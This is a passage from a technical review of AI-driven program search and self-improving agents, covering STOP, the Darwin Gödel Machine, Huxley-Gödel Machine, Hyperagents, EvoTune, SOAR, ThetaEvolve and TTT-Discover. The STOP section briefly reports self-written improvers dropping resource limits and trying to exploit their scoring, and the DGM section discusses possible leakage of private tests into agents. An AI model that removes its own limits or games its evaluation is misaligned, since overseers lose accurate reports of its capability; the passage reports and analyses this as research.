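In circle packing, OpenEvolve and GEPA both stopped at 2.541, the score of the grid with one extra circle, and the new method scored well above that. Its gains on two other tasks are small enough that chance could explain them. On the Heilbronn problem, its lead over GEPA is about the size of the variation between runs, and in packing circles into a rectangle, it raised ShinkaEvolve's average from 2.332 to 2.349.

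This comparison did not include independent sampling. Gideoni and colleagues' independent samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 2.626 on the same circle-packing problem. The models and budgets differ, but recombination evidently isn't necessary to reach packings of this quality.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with a majority vote over independent samples on recent competitive programming problems, using equal compute per problem. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a single attempt solved 28.3% of the problems, the majority vote 29.4%, a tree search 34.0% and the new method 37.1%. The ranking was the same with two smaller models. Part of the new method's lead may come from better selection, because it chose its answer using checks the model had written, while the vote relied on agreement among samples. Applying the same checks to the independent samples would show how much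 of the lead comes from selection.

The only experiment that removed parts of the method used logic puzzles, where the search supplied training examples for a small model. Removing the four operations made the results worse, and removing the smaller goals lowered them to about the level of ordinary sampling or below, even though the search could still recombine candidates. On those puzzles at least, more varied candidates were of little use without a score to identify the promising ones.

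## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a frozen model that edits its own agent code

In nearly all the searches so far, the model edits a program for some outside task, while the code that runs the search stays the same. But a frozen model can also edit its own scaffold, so a slightly different agent makes the next edit.

### What an edit can change

The difference matters because the chance that the next proposal helps depends on the current program, the scaffold and the model's weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) defines an agent as the combination of weights and scaffold.

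| What the edits change | What stays fixed | Can the agent get better at making edits? |
|---|---|---|
| A program for an outside task | Scaffold and weights | No |
| The agent's own scaffold | Weights | Yes, through better tools, prompts and workflow |
| The weights | Usually the scaffold | Yes, because the model itself changes |

When the edits only change an outside program, they don't make the agent better at finding improvements. The chance of a useful proposal can still vary, since some programs are easier to improve than others. In the six-change example, the chance was one in twenty at every step, so the search took 120 proposals on average.

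If instead each accepted edit also makes the agent 1.5 times as likely to find the next one, the six changes take about 55 proposals in total, and the last takes fewer than three. Improvements compound this way only if the edits change what generates the proposals, either the scaffold or the weights.

Compounding isn't guaranteed in either case. A search tends to find the easy improvements first. If each change is also 1.5 times as hard to find as the one before, the two effects cancel and the search takes 120 proposals again. If the edits raise the agent's score on its tasks without making it better at editing, nothing offsets the growing difficulty, and the total rises to about 416 proposals. An edit can also damage the tools the agent needs for its next edit.

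### STOP: an improver that improves itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that edited its own scaffold. The system starts with a short program called an improver, which takes a solution to a task and a function that scores solutions, prompts a language model for better solutions, and returns the best one. The researchers then give the improver its own code as the solution to improve. Each candidate improver's score is the average quality of the solutions it produces on ordinary tasks. The improver produced in one round carries out the next.

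The main test task was learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used known search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. With the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improvers got worse, so self-editing seems to need a model that is already fairly good at it.

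The researchers also took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tested it on five new tasks. It beat the original improver on all of them, but by very different margins. On 3-SAT, where the goal is to find values that satisfy many logical conditions at once, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

Zelikman and colleagues write that "this is not full recursive self-improvement", since the model never changes. They also note that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself. In an earlier design, the improver's prompt contained limits on resource use. Later improvers dropped them and tried to exploit the scoring, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

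### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. According to *Goedel Machines*, such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits that Gödel's theorems place on proof. But nobody can prove, for example, that giving a language model another tool will make it a better programmer. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore replaces the proof with benchmark tests.

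DGM starts with one simple agent, which runs on a frozen model and has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each of the 80 iterations then produces a new agent:

1. Software picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and words it like a feature request for a software project.
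3. The parent carries out the request in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is low.

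The chance that the software picks a given parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27. The software is therefore nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children gets 0.05, so it still has a small chance. This can help a search cross a fitness valley. On SWE-bench Verified, the final agent's lineage includes two agents that scored lower than their parents.

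SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can change the code of real Python projects to resolve reported problems and pass private tests. On a 200-task subset, DGM raised its agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0%, about the same as the best open-source agent with independently checked results. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

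The improved agents had tools for viewing selected lines of a file and for replacing a passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best result.

### What self-editing added to the search

Some of this gain would have come from any search that keeps good agents and edits them further. To separate the effects, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran versions of DGM with one part changed. The Polyglot scores in this table are for the 50 tasks used during the search.

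| Version | Who makes the edits | Which agent they change | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| DGM | The parent itself | Any in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | The starting agent | Any in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | The parent itself | The best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The parent itself | The newest that can edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |

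The fixed-editor version is the most relevant to this question. Its edits build on earlier agents' code, so it is still a sequential search, but the agent that makes the edits never improves. On SWE-bench Verified, it gained 19 points, compared with 30 for DGM. Sequential search therefore achieved nearly two thirds of DGM's gain, and self-editing seems to have added the other 11 points. On Polyglot, the fixed-editor version gained 14 points, compared with 24 for DGM.

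The evidence for those extra points is fairly weak. The paper reports repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3%. The fixed editor's 28.0% is well below that, but it appears to come from a single run, and the gap between 28% and 38% is only five tasks out of 50. The greedy version also edits itself, yet it did no better than the fixed editor on SWE-bench Verified and solved only one more task on Polyglot. Self-editing may therefore help only with a good way of choosing parents, or some of the differences may be due to chance.

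On SWE-bench Verified, the fixed-editor and no-archive runs also cost less than half as much as the DGM run, at about $10,000 each. Extending the fixed-editor run might not have helped much, because its progress had slowed early, but starting a second run from the beginning might have.

The share of new agents that could still edit code is a more direct sign that self-editing helps. It was 51.3% (41 of 80) for DGM and 32.5% (26 of 80) for the fixed editor. DGM may have done better because its later agents no longer had to overwrite whole files. However, an agent that can still edit code isn't necessarily an improvement. Compounding would also require the chance of a useful edit to keep rising during the run, and these percentages can't show that because they cover the whole run.

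The no-archive version is a weak control for testing whether keeping weaker agents helps, and the greedy version is a better one. The no-archive version continues from the newest agent that can edit code, even if that agent is worse than its parent, so it resembles the chains without selection that Gurkan and colleagues studied. Its poor result mainly shows that a search needs selection.

In DGM, the same o1 model, with the same instructions, writes every feature request. The agents can get better at carrying out these requests, but they don't choose what to change.

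The experiment also did not compare the Darwin Gödel Machine with independent sampling. A model given the same records of failed tasks might need only one generation to write an agent with line-based editing and repeated attempts. The experiment does not rule this out, and these features are easy to describe.

### Other models and private tests

If the edits improved the scaffold in general, the final agent should also do better with a different model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing the model in the starting agent and in the best evolved agent:

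| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

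The SWE-bench Verified agent transfers well, and it improves on the starting scaffold by more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the original model. In the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, so on this benchmark switching to a newer model did not bring the improvement that a better scaffold did.

On Polyglot, by contrast, the evolved agent scored only about one point higher than the starting agent with either Claude model. The researchers count this as transfer too, but it suggests that many of the edits corrected problems specific to o3-mini. Switching the starting agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score by 17.8 points, slightly more than the whole self-editing run did. A large gain from scaffold edits may therefore be due more to the original model's weakness than to the power of the search.

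The agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, only 4.5 points above the starting agent.

This transfer matters partly because information about the tests could leak into the agents. When o1 writes a feature request, its prompt includes the private tests for the failed task. The agents don't have access to those tests while solving a task, but o1 could in principle tell a parent agent to build in the right answer. o1 is instructed to propose improvements that aren't specific to one problem or project. The researchers inspected the logs and the agents' code and found no sign of memorised solutions. Built-in answers to SWE-bench Verified tasks also wouldn't help an agent on Polyglot.

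The agents can still overfit to a particular set of tests, though more mildly. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both, so about seven points of the gain did not carry over to the full benchmark. The 50.0% score on SWE-bench Verified may also be somewhat too high, because the 200 tasks behind it helped to decide which agent was best.

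Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had screened its tasks to make sure they could be solved, but they also thought models had probably seen the benchmark in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) now rates it as flawed. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. These issues make the 50.0% score hard to interpret as a measure of programming ability. They matter less for comparing the starting agent with the evolved one, because both used the same model and faced the same tests.

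### When a majority vote beats an evolved scaffold

An experiment by Gideoni and colleagues shows that selecting scaffolds on a small test set can go badly wrong. They used three methods to design scaffolds in which a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answers questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One was ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs other agents, as in the fixed-editor version of DGM. The other two were ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling, which evaluated 50 separately written scaffolds.

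Each method picked its best scaffold using the 2024 questions, and the researchers tested that scaffold on the 2025 questions. All three scaffolds did worse than a majority vote, a simple scaffold that asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two sets, while the majority vote's fell by about 5%.

The cause was mostly noise. The model's answers vary between attempts, and the searches had tested each scaffold on only about 90 answers, so a scaffold could easily win by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the winners ten times instead of three, their scores on the 2024 questions fell too. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold then had a 49% chance of beating the independently sampled one in a single test, so the evolutionary search had produced no measurable gain.

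Better testing helped more than a better search. The researchers retested the most promising independently sampled scaffolds with more repetitions and chose among them with a rule that accounts for the spread of results. The chosen scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

The experiment didn't include DGM, and this kind of noise can't explain DGM's main result, a gain of 30 points. With 200 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of only about 3.5 points. The 11-point gap between DGM and the fixed editor is much less certain. Parent choice is also noisy, because many agents are scored on 60 tasks or fewer, which gives a standard error of about six points.

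The evolved agent sometimes makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best, which is a form of independent sampling inside the scaffold. The researchers acknowledge that their better agents generally cost more to run than the starting agent. A fair test would let the starting agent make several attempts at the same cost per task, with the same model choosing among them. The DGM experiments also lack this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 30-point gain comes from better tools and how much from more attempts.

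### Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging agents by their descendants

DGM is based on the assumption that agents that score well on programming tasks will also be good at improving their own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this assumption often fails. An agent's benchmark score correlated only weakly with the success of its descendants, and some mediocre agents had more successful descendants than high-scoring ones.

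Their system, HGM, therefore rates a parent by the share of attempted tasks that its clade solved, where the clade is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30 and its two children solve 18 each, while agent B solves 24 and its two children solve 30 and 33. DGM's formula ranks A higher because A's own score is higher, but HGM ranks B higher because B's clade solves 48% of its tasks and A's only 37%.

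HGM randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade, based on that clade's results so far, and edits the agent whose clade gets the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so its draw can still be the highest.

HGM also separates testing from editing. DGM tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine. HGM runs one task at a time and can return to an older agent that looks more promising, so it uses less computation on bad agents.

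Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a system with perfect knowledge of a clade's future productivity could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions about which changes to accept. Their proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every self-edit uses the same amount. In practice, HGM can only estimate this productivity from the descendants produced so far, so the theorem explains the choice of measure but doesn't guarantee good results.

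On SWE-bench Verified, HGM scored 56.67% and used 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours than an earlier system. DGM and SICA, another self-editing agent, scored between 50% and 53.33%. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as a loop in which the best agent so far makes the next edit, much like the greedy version of DGM. The scores would fit a test set of 60 tasks, in which case HGM led by two to four tasks. SICA also ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. The saving in computation may therefore matter more than the higher score.

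HGM's search used GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench Verified, but the best agent it found also worked with a stronger model. With GPT-5 on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, the agent matched the best officially checked result of a human-designed agent.

### Hyperagents: editing the part that makes the edits

HGM changes how the search picks parents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents change how they decide what to improve, a step that is fixed in DGM. In this system, called DGM-Hyperagents, each agent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent can therefore change both how it looks for improvements and how it makes them. The language model remains frozen, and the main experiments also keep the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed.

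On Polyglot, the extra freedom brought no clear benefit. The new system's score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while DGM's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers consider the two comparable and note that the new system was not designed specifically for coding.

They expected a larger difference on other tasks, where skill at the task doesn't imply skill at editing code. These included predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions, which define what a simulated robot should learn to do. The table gives the median score on new tasks over five runs of 100 iterations each.

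| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The fixed meta agent plays the same role as DGM's fixed editor, but this time there are five runs per version. The full system significantly outperformed the version with the fixed meta agent on both tasks, which is better evidence for self-editing than the original DGM paper provides. The full system didn't significantly outperform the DGM version with instructions rewritten by hand, so a person could achieve about as much by adapting the fixed step.

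The zeros for paper review exaggerate the difference, though. A coin toss would predict half of the decisions correctly, but the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. In most runs, the fixed meta agent evidently never corrected the format, which the researchers could have done with a few lines of code. The robot task is more informative because the fixed meta agent made progress there, but much less than the full system.

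Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also measured the ability to improve more directly. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They then froze each meta agent's code and let it make 50 attempts to improve a task agent. The result is the increase in the task agent's test score:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median increase in score |
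|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Every row used the same model, and nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. This is the clearest evidence among these systems that editing a scaffold can make a frozen model better at producing further improvements. But the task agent again started at zero because of its output format, so some of the increase must come from fixing the format, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

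The meta agents had added features to themselves, including a log of scores across iterations and a memory for conclusions and plans. According to one stored note, one version of the paper reviewer was accurate but rejected too many papers, another was more balanced but less accurate, and the next edit should combine them.

To test whether the improvements compound, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the evolved agents continue editing themselves on the mathematics task for 200 iterations. The evolved agents reached a median score of 0.640, while agents that began from scratch reached 0.610, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Any head start from the earlier runs had largely disappeared by the end. That could be because both groups were approaching the best score this model can reach, or because the benefit of a better editor doesn't keep growing. The researchers state that their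 results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

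## When the model also learns during the search

The Hyperagents experiments did not show whether the frozen model was limiting further improvement. One way to find out is to run the same search twice, once with fixed weights and once while training the model on the programs the search finds.

### FunSearch with and without training

Surina, Mansouri and colleagues made this comparison in *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* (2025) using EvoTune, which adds training to a FunSearch-style search. Each prompt contains two earlier programs with their scores, and the model replies with eight new ones. After every 3,200 programs, EvoTune pairs better and worse replies to the same prompt and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more probable. The control is the same search without the training.

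One task was bin packing, where a program decides which bin should receive each arriving item. The program's gap is the percentage of bins it uses beyond a theoretical minimum, so lower is better. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, the best program after 22,400 samples had a gap of 3.45% on new test instances without training the model during the search, and 3.13% with training. If the minimum is 200 bins, that is about 6.9 extra bins compared with 6.3.

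The other tasks were the travelling salesman problem, where the gap is how much longer a route is than the best one, and flatpack, which involves covering a grid with blocks. The table gives the best program's test gap, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Model | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | Llama 3.2 1B | 3.45 | 3.13 |
| Bin packing | Phi 3.5 Mini | 2.92 | 2.59 |
| Bin packing | Granite 3.1 2B | 2.84 | 2.73 |
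| Travelling salesman | Llama 3.2 1B | 2.540 | 2.530 |
| Travelling salesman | Phi 3.5 Mini | 2.555 | 2.530 |
| Travelling salesman | Granite 3.1 2B | 2.503 | 2.497 |
| Flatpack | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.138 | 0.120 |
| Flatpack | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.116 | 0.107 |
| Flatpack | Granite 3.1 2B | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The headline difference of 0.32 is weak evidence on its own, because each average has a standard error of 0.15 and the difference is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors. The average of each run's 50 best programs is a steadier measure. By that measure, the gap was 3.77% without training and 3.21% with it, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Training also did better in eight of the nine rows and tied in the other.

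The frozen search was still improving when it ended. With Llama, its bin-packing gap fell from 4.21% after 9,600 samples to 3.79% after 16,000 and 3.45% after 22,400. At the latest rate, about 6,000 more samples would have brought it to 3.13%. Both versions received the same number of samples, but training used additional compute, and Surina and colleagues leave accounting for it to future work. On this evidence, training made the search faster, and a somewhat longer frozen search might have caught up.

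The test instances were new to the programs, but each model trained on the same task it was searching. EvoTune therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on bin packing would become better at another task, such as planning routes.

### A search that levels off

Search with a frozen model did level off in an experiment in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025). The paper's system, SOAR, solves puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a Python program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For each puzzle, SOAR first generates 3,000 programs independently, then makes 3,000 edits to promising ones, using the results of running them. It chooses its answers by a weighted vote among the programs.

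SOAR then fine-tunes the model on these attempts and searches again. Most attempts fail, so it also turns failures into training examples. If a puzzle requires rotating the grid and a program mirrors it instead, the program is a correct solution to a different puzzle whose answers are the mirrored grids. The only edits SOAR trains on are those that turned a wrong program into a right one.

The next table gives the percentage of 400 test puzzles solved. The first two columns of results are for frozen models with the same number of programs.

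| Model | 6,000 independent programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 edits | Trained on its own programs | Trained on all five models' programs | Also trained on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.6 | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 12.9 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.5 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
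| Mistral Large 2 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

Editing raised every frozen model's score and more than doubled the smallest model's. The comparison doesn't control for the number of tokens, because the editing prompts also contain a program and its results. The frozen 7B model's score stopped rising after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle, but the trained versions scored well above that plateau.

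The smallest model's score rose from 14.3% to 36.3%, but only about six points of that gain came from training on programs from its own search. Another 13 came with programs from all five models, including much larger ones, and more rounds of search. The last three came from training on the test puzzles, using their examples but not the hidden answers.

On the training puzzles, four rounds of search and training raised scores by 19 to 27 points, depending on the model. The 14B model's largest gain came in the first round, from 34.8% to 44.4%, and the other three rounds together added about 14 points. We would expect gains to shrink like this if each round uses up some of the easier improvements.

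Fine-tuning took little computation compared with the search. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, but SOAR trains on at most 100 examples per puzzle and generates 6,000 programs. Pourcel and colleagues estimate that training adds 5% to the computation, and they gave the frozen 7B model 12,600 attempts to account for one round of training and a second search. The trained version still did far better. However, according to the captions, this comparison covers the training puzzles, where SOAR had used the correct answers to choose its training examples.

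The model's scores on the test puzzles were already much higher before the final stage, when it had not yet trained on them. This is evidence that the model itself improved on new problems. The test puzzles are the same kind as those it had trained on, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at programming in general.

### Training on a single open problem

A search for a mathematical record has no set of similar puzzles to train on, so the system described in *ThetaEvolve* trains its model on the one problem it is trying to solve. At each step, the system picks 32 parents from its archive and has the model write 16 edits of each. Reinforcement learning then makes the edits that scored well more probable and the others less probable. The system gives a negative score to any reply that returns an old program unchanged.

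The researchers ran the search with and without training, three times each, and let the frozen version run longer. The table shows average best scores. The Hadamard task is to fill a 29-by-29 grid with 1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible.

| Task | Model size | Trained | Frozen, same number of steps | Frozen, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 1.5B | 2.3498 | 2.0265 | 2.0991 |
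| Circle packing | 8B | 2.635984 | 2.635420 | 2.635954 |
| Third autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.5B | 1.6412 | 1.6831 | 1.6766 |
| Third autocorrelation problem | 8B | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 |
| Hadamard (higher is better) | 1.5B | 0.4808 | 0.3264 | 0.4920 |
| Hadamard | 8B | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | 8B | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |

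The trained models did better than the frozen ones in every comparison at the same number of steps. They also did better in most comparisons where the frozen model ran longer, which meant three times as many steps for the 1.5B model and about 1.5 times as many for the 8B model. On the Hadamard task, however, the frozen 1.5B model did better on average than the trained one after three times as many steps.

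The extra steps don't quite equalize the compute. ThetaEvolve trains on every program it generates, so by the arithmetic for SOAR, a step with training uses roughly four times as much compute as a frozen one. In practice the difference is smaller, because computers process text faster in training than in generation. The longer runs are therefore a reasonable match for the 1.5B model and a less generous one for the 8B model.

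Whether the frozen search had levelled off depends on the task. On the third autocorrelation problem, the 8B model's best score was 1.5084 after 65 steps and had not changed after 100, nearly 18,000 programs later. Training improved it to 1.4930. On the Hadamard task, the frozen small model was still improving.

In its best run on circle packing, the frozen 8B model scored 2.635983, above AlphaEvolve's original record. Training changed that score only in the sixth decimal place. The 1.5B model gained much more from training, but its best trained run scored 2.5225, below the 2.5414 of a five-by-five grid with one extra circle. Replacing the 1.5B model with the frozen 8B model raised the score far more than training the 1.5B model did.

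TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, describe, also trains on one problem, but it rewards exceptional programs more strongly. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises a model's average reward. A search for a record needs only one excellent program, even if most of the others are bad. TTT-Discover therefore multiplies each program's influence on training by

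e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1,

where R is the program's reward and the average covers all the programs written from the same starting point. The exponential factor is the one SMCEvolve uses to select parents, but here it changes the model.

Suppose four programs have rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. An ordinary method would encourage the last two, because they are above the average of 0.85. With β at 20, the formula gives them −0.99, −0.94, −0.53 and +2.46, so training encourages only the best program. The real system adjusts β for each starting program and adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It also favours starting programs whose best descendant scored highly, and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

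Each run generates 512 programs at each of 50 steps and costs about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The frozen controls used the same model and the same total number of programs, 25,600. The first three rows below are mathematical problems, and the last two are programs for graphics chips, with times in microseconds.

| Problem | Independent sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover | Best earlier result |
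|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| Triangular matrix multiplication, H100 chip (lower is better) | 5,390 | – | 1,161 | 1,371 |
| DeepSeek attention kernel, MI300X chip (lower is better) | 2,286 | – | 1,669 | 1,654 |

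TTT-Discover beat its frozen controls on every problem in the table and set records on three of them. The difference was most striking in matrix multiplication, where its program ran 4.6 times as fast as the best independent sample. On Erdős's problem, though, independent sampling alone beat the earlier record and achieved more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement.

These controls don't isolate the effect of training. Independent sampling lacks both the archive and the training, so the gap between its scores and TTT-Discover's reflects both differences. OpenEvolve edits earlier programs with a fixed model, but, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn, its prompts grew so long that many replies hit the 32,768-token limit before they were finished. The methods generate the same number of programs but don't use the same amount of compute, since TTT-Discover also trains on everything it generates.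 The final scores also don't show whether the frozen runs had levelled off.

TTT-Discover isn't meant to produce a model that is better at other problems. The matrix multiplication program also ran fast on chips that weren't used to time it during training, but this doesn't show that the model itself got better at other problems.

### Faster progress or a higher ceiling

A gain from training shows that the fixed model's proposals had begun to limit the search at that budget, but the frozen search may already have improved the results substantially. SOAR's 7B model solved 1% of the test puzzles with a single attempt and 14.3% with a frozen search. In ThetaEvolve, search with the frozen 1.5B model raised the circle-packing score from 0.96 to 2.10, and training added another 0.25.

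In the six-change example, whether the frozen search finishes depends on the budget. If training doubles the chance of each change from 0.05 to 0.1, the chain needs 60 proposals on average instead of 120. After 60 proposals, the trained search would typically be finished, while the frozen one would have made about three changes and need about 60 more proposals to finish. But if the frozen model has only a one-in-a-million chance of making the last change, its score will stay flat for as long as anyone is likely to run it.

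EvoTune's results look like the first case, because the frozen search was still improving steadily. The results for SOAR's 7B model, and for ThetaEvolve's 8B model on the third autocorrelation problem, look more like the second. But a flat score only shows that the model had stalled with those prompts and that selection rule. A better frozen model can also raise the limit, since SOAR's frozen 14B model solved as many test puzzles as the 7B model did after training on its own programs.

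### Learning from the prompt or through the weights

A frozen model can also adapt during a search, because its prompts contain programs the search has found. Someone could therefore argue that the archive of these programs already does what training would do.

The comparisons above are a partial answer, since the frozen versions of EvoTune, SOAR and ThetaEvolve also had earlier programs in their prompts, and training still helped. But we can't tell from a higher final score how much of the improvement is in the weights. When a trained model finds a better program, that program goes into the archive and improves all the later prompts, so part of the lead may come from the archive.

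To separate the two, researchers have to compare models that start with the same programs. *ThetaEvolve* reports such a test. The researchers took the 1.5B model after 150 steps of training on circle packing, froze it, and started a new search from the original program. Its programs improved faster than the untrained model's, and the best one scored better, though not quite as well as the best from the full training run. The new search started without the training run's archive, so this advantage had to come from the weights.

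The same frozen checkpoint also did better than the untrained model on tasks it had not trained on, and it often matched models that had trained on those tasks. This is the best evidence among these systems that training on one problem can improve a model's editing more generally. However, the evidence comes from a single checkpoint, which the researchers took from their best run.

To test whether the model had only learned to write edits in the right format, the researchers trained it with a reward for any well-formed edit that changed the program, regardless of the program's score. On the third autocorrelation problem, where lower is better, that model averaged 1.6783, no better than the frozen model's 1.6766, while training on real scores gave 1.6412.

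Pourcel and colleagues kept the starting programs constant in a different way. The original 14B model wrote 3,000 programs for each training puzzle, and these solved 29.7% of the puzzles. When the same frozen model edited these programs, the figure rose by about five points to 34.8%. When a version fine-tuned for editing did so, it rose by about 13 points to 42.9%. Some of the fine-tuned model's gain could be memorization, because its training data included successful edits for the same puzzles.

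The frozen models may also have had too little context. Surina and colleagues tried putting more examples in the prompt and found no considerable improvement, but their models were small and may make poor use of long prompts. Larger models can use more context, though OpenEvolve's truncated replies show that long prompts have drawbacks too. Training can draw on thousands of earlier attempts without lengthening the next prompt.

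The Hyperagents experiments showed that a scaffold can also carry a general skill to a new task. So transfer to a new problem is evidence for learning in the weights only when both models use the same scaffold and archive, as they did in the ThetaEvolve test.

Training is also a poor substitute for the archive. In another ThetaEvolve control, the model trained throughout but always edited the initial program. It did much worse than the full system, and worse even than the frozen model with an archive. The researchers explain that a model is extremely unlikely to write an advanced program directly from the initial one, so training rarely has a good example to reinforce unless the model can edit programs from earlier in the search.

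*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) combines the two ways of adapting. Its system, Guidance-TTT, uses a small model to suggest high-level changes and a much larger, frozen model to write the programs. The small model is trained during the search on the results of its suggestions, and the large model adapts only through the suggestions in its prompt.
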